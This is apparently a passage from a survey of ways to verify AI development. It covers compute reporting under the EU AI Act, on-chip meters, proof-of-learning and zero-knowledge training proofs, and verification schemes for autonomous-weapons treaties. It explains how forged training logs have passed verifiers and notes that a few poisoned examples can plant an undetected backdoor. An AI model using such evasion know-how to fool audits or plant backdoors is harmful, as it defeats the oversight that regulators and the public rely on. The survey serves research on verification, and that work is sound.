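Regulators have some ways to test a figure. Erben and colleagues suggest asking for both estimates and treating a tenfold disagreement as a warning sign. That would catch careless errors, but a dishonest developer could make two false figures agree. Cloud companies' billing records would be harder to fake, and they show the most computing a customer could have done. However, about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission can't easily reach them. A regulator could also estimate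 how much computing a model needed from how well it performs, but this would overestimate the compute used by a developer with better methods.

According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Evaluating what a model can do does not directly show how much computing went into it, so the Commission still relies on the figure the developer reports.

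The threshold is also out of date. Forecasts in the study by Erben and colleagues put the number of models above it by August 2026 at between a few dozen and about two thousand, and according to Ansari they recommended raising it to 10²⁶. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026, but Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that in April it had still not committed to a change. This does not much affect the case for better measurement, because a higher threshold would leave fewer developers to check but give each more to gain from a false figure.

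### Counters on the chip

O'Gara and colleagues proposed signed on-chip counts partly to support these thresholds. A meter would track clock cycles or some other sign of activity, ideally within a secure enclave.

Ansari compares three designs:

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted counters | The maker adds signing and limits to performance counters already on the chip | The owner can reach them through the firmware |
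| Thousands of small blocks | Each block counts down a usage allowance and has to approve further work | The blocks sit across the whole chip, with no single barrier around them |
| Guarantee processor | A separate processor in a sealed case watches all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip | One successful break-in defeats it, and nobody has measured how much it would slow the chip |

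The small blocks are Petrie's off-switches, used for a second purpose. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100, and chip space is therefore not the obstacle. Ansari suggests using adapted counters in the near term for domestic regulation, where companies are mostly cooperative, and the guarantee processor for treaties between governments that do not trust each other.

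In April 2026 Ansari rated on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the third of four readiness grades, for mechanisms that are plausible but have no working prototype. The CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years covers only development by the leading chip firms, and getting enough of the new chips into use would take about four more years. If the firms had started in December 2026, metered chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A regulator who ordered meters immediately would still have to rely on developers' own figures for years.

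Counters would solve only some of the problems that Brundage and colleagues described. They would remove the need to guess utilisation, and could record operations in each number format separately. Mixed hardware would still be a problem if some of a project's chips had no counter. Pretrained models would be even harder to account for, because the operations used to train them may have run years earlier on someone else's machines.

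A meter also can't record what an operation was for. It would count safety tests, abandoned experiments and training runs in one total, although the EU's rules treat them differently, and only the developer would have enough information to divide that total up. Signed counts would be most useful for comparing what a company's chips did with what the company says they did (section 4.2). To show that a particular training run took place, a developer would need to keep other evidence, such as saved copies of the weights.

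### Computing for academics

Many academics had left for company laboratories, partly because the companies had far more computing, and those who stayed could rarely test claims about the largest systems. In Section 4.3, Brundage and colleagues recommended that governments fund much more computing for universities so that academics could check these claims.

The report suggested that academics could use the computing power to build open alternatives to commercial systems, or to run their own copies of a company's model and find faults that they would miss by testing it over the internet. They could also use AI programs to search for weaknesses automatically, which takes a lot of computing, or repeat a company's training run to check whether it needed as much compute as the company said. Some firms already gave academics free computing, but the report considered this an unreliable long-term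 source because it would depend on how well the firms were doing. Governments could provide credits for cloud services, negotiate bulk discounts, or build their own machines.

The United States came close to this plan. In January 2023, a task force that Congress had ordered asked for $2.6 billion over six years to create a National AI Research Resource. The National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot in January 2024, as required by the same presidential order that set the 10²⁶ threshold. The pilot depended partly on contributions from companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, an arrangement Brundage and colleagues had warned about. It continued after the order was revoked, and in 2025 the foundation invited bids to run a permanent version.

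Britain built its own public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, in Bristol. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100 and opened fully in July 2025. The EU has also opened its public supercomputers to AI developers, especially start-ups.

These programmes are larger than anything academics had in 2020, but their purpose has shifted. Governments have justified them mainly by scientific progress and national competitiveness. Researchers may use the machines to check companies' claims, but few politicians mention this.

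At 40% utilisation, the whole of Isambard-AI would need about 53 days to do 10²⁵ operations and nearly a year and a half to do 10²⁶. No university will get the entire machine for that long to repeat one company's training run. Running a finished model is much easier. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit in the memory of eleven H100s. Meta has published the weights, and a public programme can provide that many chips to each of a large number of research groups. For models whose weights are secret, extra computing power doesn't help unless the company also grants access. The UK's AI Security Institute tests unreleased models, but only by agreement with their developers.

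Proposals for on-chip mechanisms have mostly left out public computing, usually without explanation. The most likely reason is that it needs no change to the chip and restricts nobody. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* covers both subjects, but it puts compute reporting under "visibility", spreading AI development within and between countries under "allocation", and remote control of hardware under "enforcement". Writers on chips took up visibility and enforcement.

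The two policies also treat academics differently. O'Gara and colleagues argue that governments should concentrate on the few companies training the most advanced models, and that covering academics and start-ups would be less practical and less desirable. Their proposals would exempt academics, whom Brundage and colleagues had wanted to act as inspectors.

Anyone who wants to confirm a training record by repeating part of the work still needs chips that the developer does not control. Shavit proposed a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

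## Proof-of-learning

In *Proof-of-Learning* (March 2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues at Toronto and Wisconsin proposed a way to show that a particular training run took place, which a count of operations cannot do. A developer would log how a model's weights changed during training, so that somebody else could later repeat parts of the training and check whether they got the same weights.

Proof-of-learning was intended for two uses, neither of which involved government oversight. The first was resolving ownership disputes. A thief who steals a finished model has the same weights as the company that trained it, but only the company has the training log, which a court or arbiter would examine. The second was checking training done on outside computers. A model's owner might pay strangers to do some of the work, and a few might return wrong results, either deliberately or because their machines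 were faulty, so the owner would check their logs.

Companies could already mark a model as theirs by training it to give odd answers to a few secret questions. But this changes the model, and thieves can sometimes remove the mark. Jia and colleagues wanted a method that did not change training.

### What the developer saves

The log has four parts:

- *Checkpoints:* a copy of the weights every so many steps. A step is one batch of data and the adjustment that follows it.
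- *Data order:* a list of which training examples went into each batch.
- *Data hashes:* a fingerprint of each batch, so that the developer cannot substitute other data later.
- *Settings:* the model's design, the method of adjusting the weights, and numbers such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves them.

The developer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes the result with a date. A thief who copies the published file cannot read it or claim to have published it first.

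The developer can keep the training data private until a verifier asks for a check. The developer then hands over the batches that the verifier wants to repeat, and the verifier uses the hashes to check whether they are the original ones. This can still reveal much of the data if training made many passes through it. If the verifier repeats 1% of each pass and the developer made 200 passes, about 87% of the examples will be revealed at least once. Language models usually go through their data about once, so the same check would reveal only 1% of it.

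### Repeating a few steps

The verifier first uses a standard statistical test to check that the starting weights are random numbers from the distribution the developer named. Weights fail this test after very little training. In the experiments, one network's weights failed after a single step and another's after an average of seven, when neither network could classify images much better than by guessing. A thief therefore cannot present a finished model as a random starting point. If training began from an existing model, that model needs its own log.

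The verifier then measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next. In each pass through the data, the verifier picks the few largest movements, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, and repeats the training from there with the logged data and settings. The repeat counts as a match if

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ is a checkpoint, θᵢ₊₁ is the next one in the log, xᵢ is the data the developer used between them, and g is the training procedure. g(θᵢ, xᵢ) is the verifier's own version of the next checkpoint. The function d measures the distance between two sets of weights, for instance as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. The tolerance ε is the largest distance the verifier will accept.

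Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest movements because honest training moves the weights in small steps, while a log spliced together from two unrelated runs has a jump where they meet. In the spliced logs they made, the jump was much larger than any genuine step. Checking the single largest movement in each pass would have caught it, whereas checking the same number of steps at random would have caught it only once in 390 tries.

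### Why two chips give different answers

The verifier needs a tolerance because an honest repeat of the training almost never produces exactly the same weights. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026) traces the differences mostly to rounding. A chip stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total.

A chip that keeps three significant digits can get different results for 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 depending on the order in which it adds the numbers. Working from left to right, it gets 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and the same happens when it adds the second 0.004. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. Real chips usually keep more digits, but training a model involves a huge number of sums.

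A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel circuits and combines the parts in an order that depends on the hardware, while a CPU may add the numbers one after another. Some chips combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction and round once, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, but Nvidia's do not by default. Manufacturers also use different random number generators, so the same seed gives different random numbers on different chips.

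Even one chip can give varying results. Finished language models can answer the same question differently even with all deliberate randomness switched off. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by the company Thinking Machines Lab that the main cause is the system handling each question together with a varying number of other people's questions, which changes the order in which numbers are added.

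These tiny differences grow during training because each step starts from the weights that the last one produced. Jia and colleagues measured this growth with two image-recognition networks, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, trained for 78,000 steps per run on two public collections of 50,000 small pictures. They repeated the training with the same starting weights, data order and settings, then measured the distance between the resulting networks on a scale where 1 is the typical distance between two independently trained networks of the same design.

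For ResNet-20, repeating one step at a time gave a distance of at most about 0.001. Repeating all 78,000 steps in one run gave 0.955, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated network. Software that forces a chip to do its sums in a fixed order reduced the distance to 0.569, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. It did not help with ResNet-50.

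The verifier therefore has to repeat short stretches of training and set ε above the error of an honest repeat but well below 1. The right value depends on the chips, model, data, settings and number of steps between checkpoints. Jia and colleagues suggested that the law might set an acceptable range.

The tolerance also weakens the scheme, because the verifier will accept any checkpoint within ε of the right one. It means the developer has to keep every checkpoint in full, too. If recomputed weights matched exactly, the developer could store only a short hash of each checkpoint, but nearly identical checkpoints have unrelated hashes.

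### The cost for a large model

Saving more checkpoints reduces the computation needed for checking. If a developer saves the weights once per pass through the data, as many do anyway, checking one stretch between checkpoints in each pass means repeating the whole training. If the developer saves them after every step, checking one step in each of the 200 passes means repeating only 200 of the 78,000 steps, but the developer has to keep 78,000 copies of the network. ResNet-50 has about 23 million weights, so at 4 bytes each the copies would take up about 7 terabytes.

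Language models are larger. Suppose one has one billion weights at 4 bytes each and trains for 100,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. Each checkpoint takes up 4 gigabytes, so the log of 1,000 checkpoints takes up 4 terabytes. A verifier that repeats ten of the intervals between checkpoints reruns 1,000 steps, or 1% of the training.

Most language models need more storage than this because of the method that adjusts their weights. Adam, a widely used method, keeps two running averages for every weight, and the verifier needs them to repeat a step accurately. Storing them at 4 bytes each triples the size of the log.

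| | One billion weights | One trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 4 gigabytes | 4 terabytes |
| 1,000 checkpoints | 4 terabytes | 4,000 terabytes |
| 1,000 checkpoints with running averages | 12 terabytes | 12,000 terabytes |
| Work in repeating ten stretches | 1% of training | 1% of training |

The largest log would fill 400 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. A company that can train such a model could easily afford them. Computing power is harder to supply. Training a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations, and 1% of that would take 1,000 H100s about a month at 40% utilisation. A regulator checking several developers would need a substantial data centre.

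Ten stretches may also be too few. If the developer has faked half of the 1,000 stretches, a verifier who repeats ten at random will almost certainly find a fake. The chance falls to about 65% if 10% are fake, and to less than 10% if 1% are. To have a 95% chance of finding a fake in that last case, the verifier would have to repeat about 260 stretches, more than a quarter of the training.

### The claim that faking costs as much as training

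Jia and colleagues argued that nobody could fake a log with less computation than training takes. A thief who has only the final weights could try to work backwards, looking for earlier weights that a training step would turn into the later ones. Testing each guess requires calculating a training step, so each step backwards takes at least as much computation as a step forwards. When the researchers tried this on a small network, it took roughly ten times as much computation as training. They also found that taking fewer, larger steps backwards produced errors big enough for a verifier to notice.

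They could not prove that the same was true of every method, and only conjectured it for one family of methods. By 2022 other researchers had got verifiers to accept false logs that took far less computation to make than real training.

This refutes the general claim for the 2021 scheme. A log that passes still shows that each repeated stretch of training is plausible, and a careless forgery will still fail, but passing is no longer good evidence that whoever holds the log did the training. In an ownership dispute, the publication date might still help, because the real developer could have published a log before the theft. The date is less useful to a regulator, because the developer under suspicion would publish the log itself.

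### Regulators as verifiers

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, October 2021) seems to be the earliest paper to name a regulator as the verifier. Three of its four authors had also worked on the original paper, and the fourth, Ilia Shumailov, had studied how the order of training data affects a model. The paper is about privacy. European law gives people a right to have their data deleted, so a company might have to show that a model has "unlearned" somebody's data.

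A company could offer a log of a training run that did not use the data in question. Thudi and colleagues concluded that such a log would prove little, because different batches of data can change the weights in almost the same way. The verifier also reduces millions of differences between weights to one distance, and many different sets of weights fall within the tolerance. A match therefore shows only that the logged data could have produced the next checkpoint. Thudi and colleagues argued that companies should instead have to let outsiders check the procedure they actually followed.

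They also pointed out that the 2021 scheme assumed the cheat was a thief, who has the finished weights but not the training log. A company that pretends to have deleted someone's data has the whole log of the real run and needs to alter only the steps that used that data. A developer hiding a dangerous model from a regulator is in the same position as that company, so a version of the scheme that stopped every thief might still not be enough for a regulator.

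*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023), a paper about disputes over whether a company had trained on someone's data, also named a regulator as a possible verifier. It appeared in March 2023, the month Shavit proposed using training records to inspect AI chips. Earlier papers had mentioned regulators mainly in connection with privacy, whereas Shavit wanted governments to use the records to enforce rules on how developers train large models.

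### Proofs about training data

Shavit had described the problem of confirming a training record but had not solved it. Later that year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud addressed a large part of it in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They wanted regulators, and countries that do not trust each other's claims about military AI, to be able to verify which data had produced a model. They also assumed a more determined cheat than Jia and colleagues, who had tried to stop anyone from faking a log for less than the cost of training. A government hiding a weapons project might be willing to spend more than that.

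Their scheme first limits the developer's choices. The developer hashes every training example, then hashes all of those hashes together with a random number. The result determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of one example changes the order of the whole dataset, so it is very hard to choose false data that would lead to the right weights.

The scheme also uses a property of training that Choi and colleagues believed nobody had described before. Just after a model trains on an example, it predicts that example better than similar text it has not seen, and this advantage then fades. The verifier can take some of the data that the developer says it trained on just before a checkpoint and check whether the model's advantage on that data peaks at that checkpoint. If the checkpoint is made up, there will usually be no such peak.

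By their estimate, a verifier who samples 1% of the data can test every stretch of the run this way with 1.3% of the compute used for training, and then repeat only the stretches that look suspicious.

Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens. They also tested models of up to about one billion weights from Pythia, a set whose makers had published the exact order of the training data. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training.

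The method could detect when a developer skipped even 5% of the data in a stretch. It cannot detect secretly added data in the same way, because the verifier does not have those examples to test, but repeating the stretch can reveal the addition. When Choi and colleagues added 5% computer code to one stretch of ordinary web text, the weights moved noticeably further than usual, and a repeat without the code gave different weights. But a small addition confined to a few stretches would go undetected. The method therefore cannot rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue, and Donaghy and colleagues note that a few examples can plant one.

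The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Nobody can hash the data in advance because the model produces it during training. This limitation matters more than it did in 2023 because models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

The verifier also has to see the developer's data, code and weights, and needs chips that can repeat parts of the run. Choi and colleagues suggested that the developer might first supply only hashes, then later provide the full files on a neutral cluster with no internet connection, like the one Shavit proposed. If the developer's hardware was too expensive for the verifier to buy, the developer could repeat part of the run and save checkpoints closer together, until each segment between checkpoints was small enough for the verifier to check. They called their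 methods an opening proposal and did not claim to have proved them secure.

### Repeating training exactly

Some researchers have tried to remove the tolerance by making different chips produce the same results. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the chips calculate with more digits than needed and then round the results. Two chips that differ only in the last of the extra digits will usually round to the same number. Occasionally a result falls so close to the boundary that one chip would round up and the other down, so the developer records which way it rounded and the auditor rounds the same way.

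With this method, three different Nvidia GPUs produced exactly the same weights when training ResNet-50 and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. An auditor could then compare hashes, and a mismatch would be evidence of a wrong step instead of ordinary rounding. *Hawkeye* (2026) addresses the related problem of how an auditor with only an ordinary processor can reproduce a GPU's arithmetic.

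The company Gensyn, where Donaghy and colleagues work, has done this for a whole training run. It trained Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s for about four weeks. Gensyn wrote software that adds numbers in the same order on every chip, rounds them the same way, and generates the same random numbers. The order of the data also stays the same however many chips take part. Anyone can repeat a step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and should get the same weights down to the last bit.

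Open-1B is close to the billion-weight example above. Training took 80,957 steps, and Gensyn published a checkpoint every 100. If each checkpoint includes the running averages, the full set totals about 13 terabytes at the precision Gensyn used. Gensyn also recorded a hash at every step. When faults interrupted training, it restarted from an earlier checkpoint and compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the original hashes, which was a useful test of the method under ordinary working conditions.

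An auditor with one chip has to do the work of all 48 in turn. At the speed Gensyn's software reached on its own H100s, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step and nearly two and a half years to repeat the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps. Until the volunteers have checked every step, the proof covers only part of the training.

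The main drawback is speed, as ordinary software trained about five times faster on the same 48 chips. Part of the difference comes from fixing the order of the additions, both within each chip and when chips combine their results. Hashing the weights takes about six of the roughly 28 seconds in each step, although Gensyn expects to remove most of that time. Partly because of the overhead, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as a comparable model, OLMo 2 1B, and Open-1B did worse on most tests.

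A fivefold slowdown would turn a hundred-day run into one of more than sixteen months, which no leading developer would accept voluntarily. A government could instead require reproducibility only on the model of chip the developer used. The software would then not have to produce identical results on an Apple laptop and an Nvidia GPU, and the slowdown might be much smaller. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* calls exact reproduction a "tractable engineering problem" and reports that Thinking Machines, working with another project, has extended it to reinforcement learning.

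Exact repetition closes the gap that the tolerance left, but an auditor still needs the data. Gensyn published all of its data, which a company with trade secrets would not do. Its reproducible arithmetic library, RepOps, is proprietary, so auditors have to rely on Gensyn's software. Even a perfect record of one run does not reveal other runs that a developer has kept secret.

### Cryptographic proofs

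A zero-knowledge proof could let a developer keep its data and weights secret, because it can convince a verifier that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private numbers that went into it. The developer turns the calculation into a large set of equations and produces a short file. The verifier can check this file quickly, without repeating the calculation, and has only a negligible chance of accepting a false result.

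Proving that a model gave a particular answer already takes a lot of computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving its training is much harder because training takes far longer, often involves random choices, and consists of steps that each depend on the one before. The researchers who set out the idea of a zero-knowledge proof of training in 2023 applied it to logistic regression, a simple statistical method. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 system called Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving the 78,000 steps in Jia and colleagues' experiments would take more than two years.

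Later systems are faster because they prove less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method in which the developer keeps an existing model's weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. Proving each step took about 17 seconds, or 31 with twice as many extra weights. Proving 10,000 steps at the faster rate would take about 47 hours. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in less than a fifth of a second.

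*zkUnlearner* (2025) addresses the problem Thudi and colleagues raised of showing that a developer has removed somebody's data. Proving a training step on a batch of 50 examples took less than a second, and the proof was 192 bytes long. For comparison, a typical step in training Open-1B used 4.7 million tokens.

ZkAudit, another system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, separates the proof of training from later audits. The developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later request calculations on the dataset or the weights without seeing either. A regulator could, for example, ask how much of the data came from a forbidden source. The developer would still have to pay for the original proof.

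In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer runs a test on the finished model and proves the score, rather than proving the training. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove, and for a model with 13 billion weights they took 131 seconds. The auditor could check the proof in under half a second. These times leave out some parts of a complete proof, and the proof covers a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, because expressing ordinary rounding in equations takes a lot of computation.

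The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long training took, so a regulator could use the proof for safety tests on models much too expensive to retrain. It would not help enforce a limit on computing power, because it would look the same whether the developer had used 10²⁴ operations or 10²⁶.

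## Tamper-evident records and inspections in proposals for AI arms control

In proof-of-learning, a developer keeps a private log and publishes something that makes later changes to it detectable. Gubrud and Altmann proposed a similar arrangement for armed drones nearly eight years earlier, in May 2013. They wanted a treaty banning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision, and the arrangement was meant to catch countries that violated it.

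Many arms agreements do not rely on inspections. Gubrud and Altmann wrote that states regularly respect the bans on dumdum bullets and blinding lasers, and AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, found that nearly 40% of all arms control agreements have no oversight. But cheating on autonomous weapons could bring a military advantage, and it might be very easy. A remotely controlled drone may already find, track and rank targets, and need a person only to approve the attack. One software change could let it attack without that approval.

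Gubrud and Altmann thought it "virtually impossible" to verify that a drone's software contained no option to attack autonomously, and they expected armed forces to refuse to let anyone inspect it. They proposed checking each attack afterwards instead.

### The glass box

The scheme has four steps:

1. The operator's console records each attack. The record includes the video and other data that the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
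2. The state keeps this record. A device on the console hashes the part leading up to and including the command to fire, and stores the hash with the time. Gubrud and Altmann called the device a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, its hardware and software would be public.
3. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check that the box works, and copy the hashes and times.
4. If somebody suspects that a weapon acted on its own, the organisation asks the state for the record, hashes it, and compares the result with the hash it already holds.

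Until that last step, the organisation has nothing worth stealing. A spy who copied its whole database would get only strings of random-looking characters.

The weapon would also carry a glass box, which would detect a launch, store the time, and hash the weapon's own data. Just after the attack, the console would send its hash and time over the radio link, and the weapon's box would store those as well. If the console's box timed the command at 14:03:07 and the weapon's box timed the launch at 14:03:09, the command could have caused the launch. A launch at 14:03:05 would have come too early to be caused by that command. The two clocks would have to agree very closely for this comparison to work.

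### What a matching hash proves

A match shows that the state has not altered the record since the box hashed it, so the state can't invent a human operator after being accused.

A matching hash does not show that the record was true when the console made it. A state could have someone at the console press the button whenever a computer chose a target, and the box would hash that footage like any other. Gubrud and Altmann accepted that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command, and aimed for a trail of evidence that would be hard to forge. A cheat would have to fake the video, the operator's hands, the identity codes and both clocks during the attack itself, without knowing whether anyone would ever investigate it.

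The hashes also can't reveal an attack that nobody recorded. Gubrud and Altmann wanted states to register every remotely operated weapon, so a registered drone that had fired without leaving a hash would look suspicious, but there would be no records to compare for an unregistered drone. They thought the scheme, together with ordinary inspections and investigations, would be enough for weapons aimed at people and lesser military targets, but that strategic weapons might need stronger measures.

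In April 2014, as governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, Gubrud (2014) wrote in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a post with Altmann, that the paper had "not received wide recognition". The post added the possibility of routine random checks, so that a state could not assume that only suspicious attacks would be questioned.

### Altmann's 2024 version

A decade later, Altmann (2024) presented the scheme again in more detail in *Verification Is Possible*. States would hand over records only once the records had lost their military value, perhaps months after an attack but probably not much more than a year. The treaty organisation would choose attacks to check at random or in response to a challenge. Grounds for a challenge might include a reaction too fast for a human, or a swarm that split into more groups than any plausible number of operators could control.

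Altmann also covered weapons that blow themselves up on impact, whose glass boxes inspectors could never collect. Such a weapon would send its data to the control station just before the attack, and the station would compute both hashes. This weakens the check, because a state that falsified the data going into the station could falsify both records together. The gap is serious, since exploding drones are now among the most common weapons in Ukraine. Jamming is also a problem because a drone that loses its radio link can no longer show that it was in contact with a person, which is when its owner has most reason to let it continue alone.

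Altmann thought that the technology and the cost were minor obstacles, because armed forces already routinely record remote attacks. But the boxes still needed development and testing, and nobody had systematically studied how a state might cheat. He considered political will the main problem. More than 100 states had called for a binding agreement, but ten opposed it and the talks required consensus. According to GIGA (2026), published by a research institute in Hamburg, no binding international law governs autonomous weapons yet, so there is no organisation to collect the hashes. Altmann suggested that states could start without a treaty by giving the hashes to an intermediary they trusted.

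### Opening part of a weapon

Gubrud and Altmann had given up on inspecting software in advance. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tried to make such inspections workable by reducing how much inspectors would have to see. Mittelsteadt pointed out that a drone is a collection of subsystems, such as navigation, communications and weapons release, and that a rule about the use of force concerns only a few of them. Experts had assumed that inspectors needed all of a weapon's code, because a program hidden anywhere might control the trigger.

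Under one proposal, states would open only a few verification zones to inspectors. They could keep everything else secret in quarantine zones, and inspectors would assume that AI controlled it.

His example is a military drone that must not use force without a human decision. The fuel system is irrelevant to this, so it stays closed. Inspectors examine the weapons-release subsystem to see whether it contains AI, then trace where its instructions come from. The drone passes if they come only from other open subsystems that lead back to a person. It fails if any come from a quarantine zone, because an AI might be sending them.

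To make the tracing easier, a short program called a checkpoint would run at the edge of each verification zone and block unauthorised instructions. It could let a navigation AI send coordinates to the weapon but not an order to fire. Designers could also avoid physically connecting the weapon to the closed systems.

This would establish who can give the order, but that person might be relying on an AI in a quarantine zone that picked the target and recommended firing. Gubrud and Altmann's record deals with this a little better because it includes what the operator saw.

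Mittelsteadt acknowledged that existing weapons would probably not suit his method, because their subsystems are too interconnected. Checkpoints might slow a weapon down, and opening parts of it would help hackers. He expected changes to come gradually as armed forces replaced their equipment, and compared this with disarmament under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States was still destroying its stocks more than two decades after joining the convention, and finished in 2023.

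### Looking for AI chips inside weapons

If a state refused to show any software, inspectors could look for AI chips. A weapons-release subsystem with no AI chip and no connection to one elsewhere would probably not be under AI control. Mittelsteadt cited a McKinsey forecast that within five years 70% of the chips in AI systems would be of a type used only for AI. Inspecting a circuit board would also reveal much less about a weapon's design than reading its code.

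He recommended this only as a first check, because ordinary processors can also run AI, though usually more slowly. He thought that large drones and vehicles would need AI chips to react in time, and that an army paying millions for an autonomous vehicle would be unlikely to give it a slow processor. Small drones might not need AI chips. A compact program for spotting objects needs roughly ten billion operations per image, so processing ten images a second takes about 10¹¹ operations per second, which a good laptop processor can do.

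Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, applied the idea to wreckage, which investigators can examine without the owner's consent. Ukraine and Russia have both built more than a million drones and lose many of them. Kallenborn argued that finding an AI chip in a downed drone would not prove that the drone had chosen its own target, because the chip might only have helped guide it after a person chose the target, but that the absence of a chip would be strong evidence against autonomy.

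That seems too confident for small drones, given what Mittelsteadt said about ordinary processors. Many cheap processors now include AI circuits, so an investigator may not find a separate AI chip even in a drone that depends on AI. Kallenborn's other test, whether the drone could receive commands at all, is probably more useful.

### Checking for changes after an inspection

Mittelsteadt suggested a way to catch a state that changed a weapon's software after an inspection. Inspectors would hash the code they had read, keep the hash, and compare it with a new hash on a later visit. A difference would show that the code had changed. He also imagined a device inside the weapon that would periodically hash the code and broadcast the result.

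He worried that somebody might find a flaw in the hash function, but thought this extremely unlikely. The owner could cheat more easily by giving the device a clean copy of the code while the weapon runs another. Remote attestation would prevent this, but the weapon would then need a root of trust that the other side believes in. Every legitimate software update would also change the hash, so inspectors might have to return after each security fix.

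Mittelsteadt also considered monitoring the weapon from outside. Electronic devices give off faint electromagnetic signals, known as Van Eck radiation, and intelligence agencies have long tried to read secrets from them. The signals from a complicated machine are too jumbled to reveal its programs, which Mittelsteadt saw as an advantage. A sensor attached to the drone would record the patterns that the inspected code produced in a "dictionary". An unfamiliar pattern would be a reason to inspect the drone again.

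Researchers funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, had detected malicious software more than 99% of the time using nearly the same method. Mittelsteadt gave several reasons why a drone might be harder to check. The signals a circuit gives off change as it ages, and power lines and radar jammers interfere with those signals. AI programs also handle very varied data, and some change as they learn.

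False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed changes. If each drone's sensor checked once a minute and gave a false alarm once in a thousand checks, each drone would produce more than one false alarm a day, and a fleet of 500 would produce about 700. Mittelsteadt argued that an uncertain warning could still be useful, but at that rate inspectors would soon have to ignore most warnings.

### From weapons to data centres

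By 2023 most technical work on verifying AI agreements had moved from weapons to the data centres where developers train models. Baker (2023) studied three types of nuclear agreement in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* and concluded that, with enough preparation, checking AI development on thousands of specialised chips would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already handled.

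Proposals for AI arms control still let the inspected party keep its records private. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) explain that states want this because monitoring that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses to an enemy. In Shavit's 2023 design, a developer keeps the full record of a training run and gives the verifier hashes of it, which the verifier compares with weights that the chips have logged.

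A verifier can repeat part of a training run, but not an air strike. If the repeat gives different weights, the record was false when the developer made it, which a hash alone could never show. Proof-of-learning has its own weaknesses, but it at least tests whether the record was accurate to begin with, which Gubrud and Altmann had to leave unchecked.

Shavit's design covers only very large training runs, so it would miss some harmful models. Shavit gives the example of image-recognition models for terrorist drones.

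Later authors seem to have arrived at the private record independently. Shavit took it from proof-of-learning and lists Mittelsteadt only among general works on AI arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, with Baker as lead author, cites neither Mittelsteadt nor Gubrud and Altmann. Mittelsteadt cites Gubrud's 2014 post twice, but only on the difficulty of inspecting software, and does not discuss the hashed records that Gubrud proposed there as the solution.

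The proposals have some personal links through Miles Brundage, whom Mittelsteadt thanked and who later advised Shavit and co-wrote the 2025 paper. But committing to a secret with a hash and revealing it later is a standard cryptographic technique, and anyone trying to reconcile secrecy with inspection might well think of it independently.

### Private records in 2026

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the closest successor to the glass box. It proposes taps on every cable that carries information into or out of an AI data centre. The taps hash all the traffic, and the owner keeps the original data. An auditor can later pick any part of the traffic and require the owner to send the original to a secure facility, which checks it without revealing it to the auditor.

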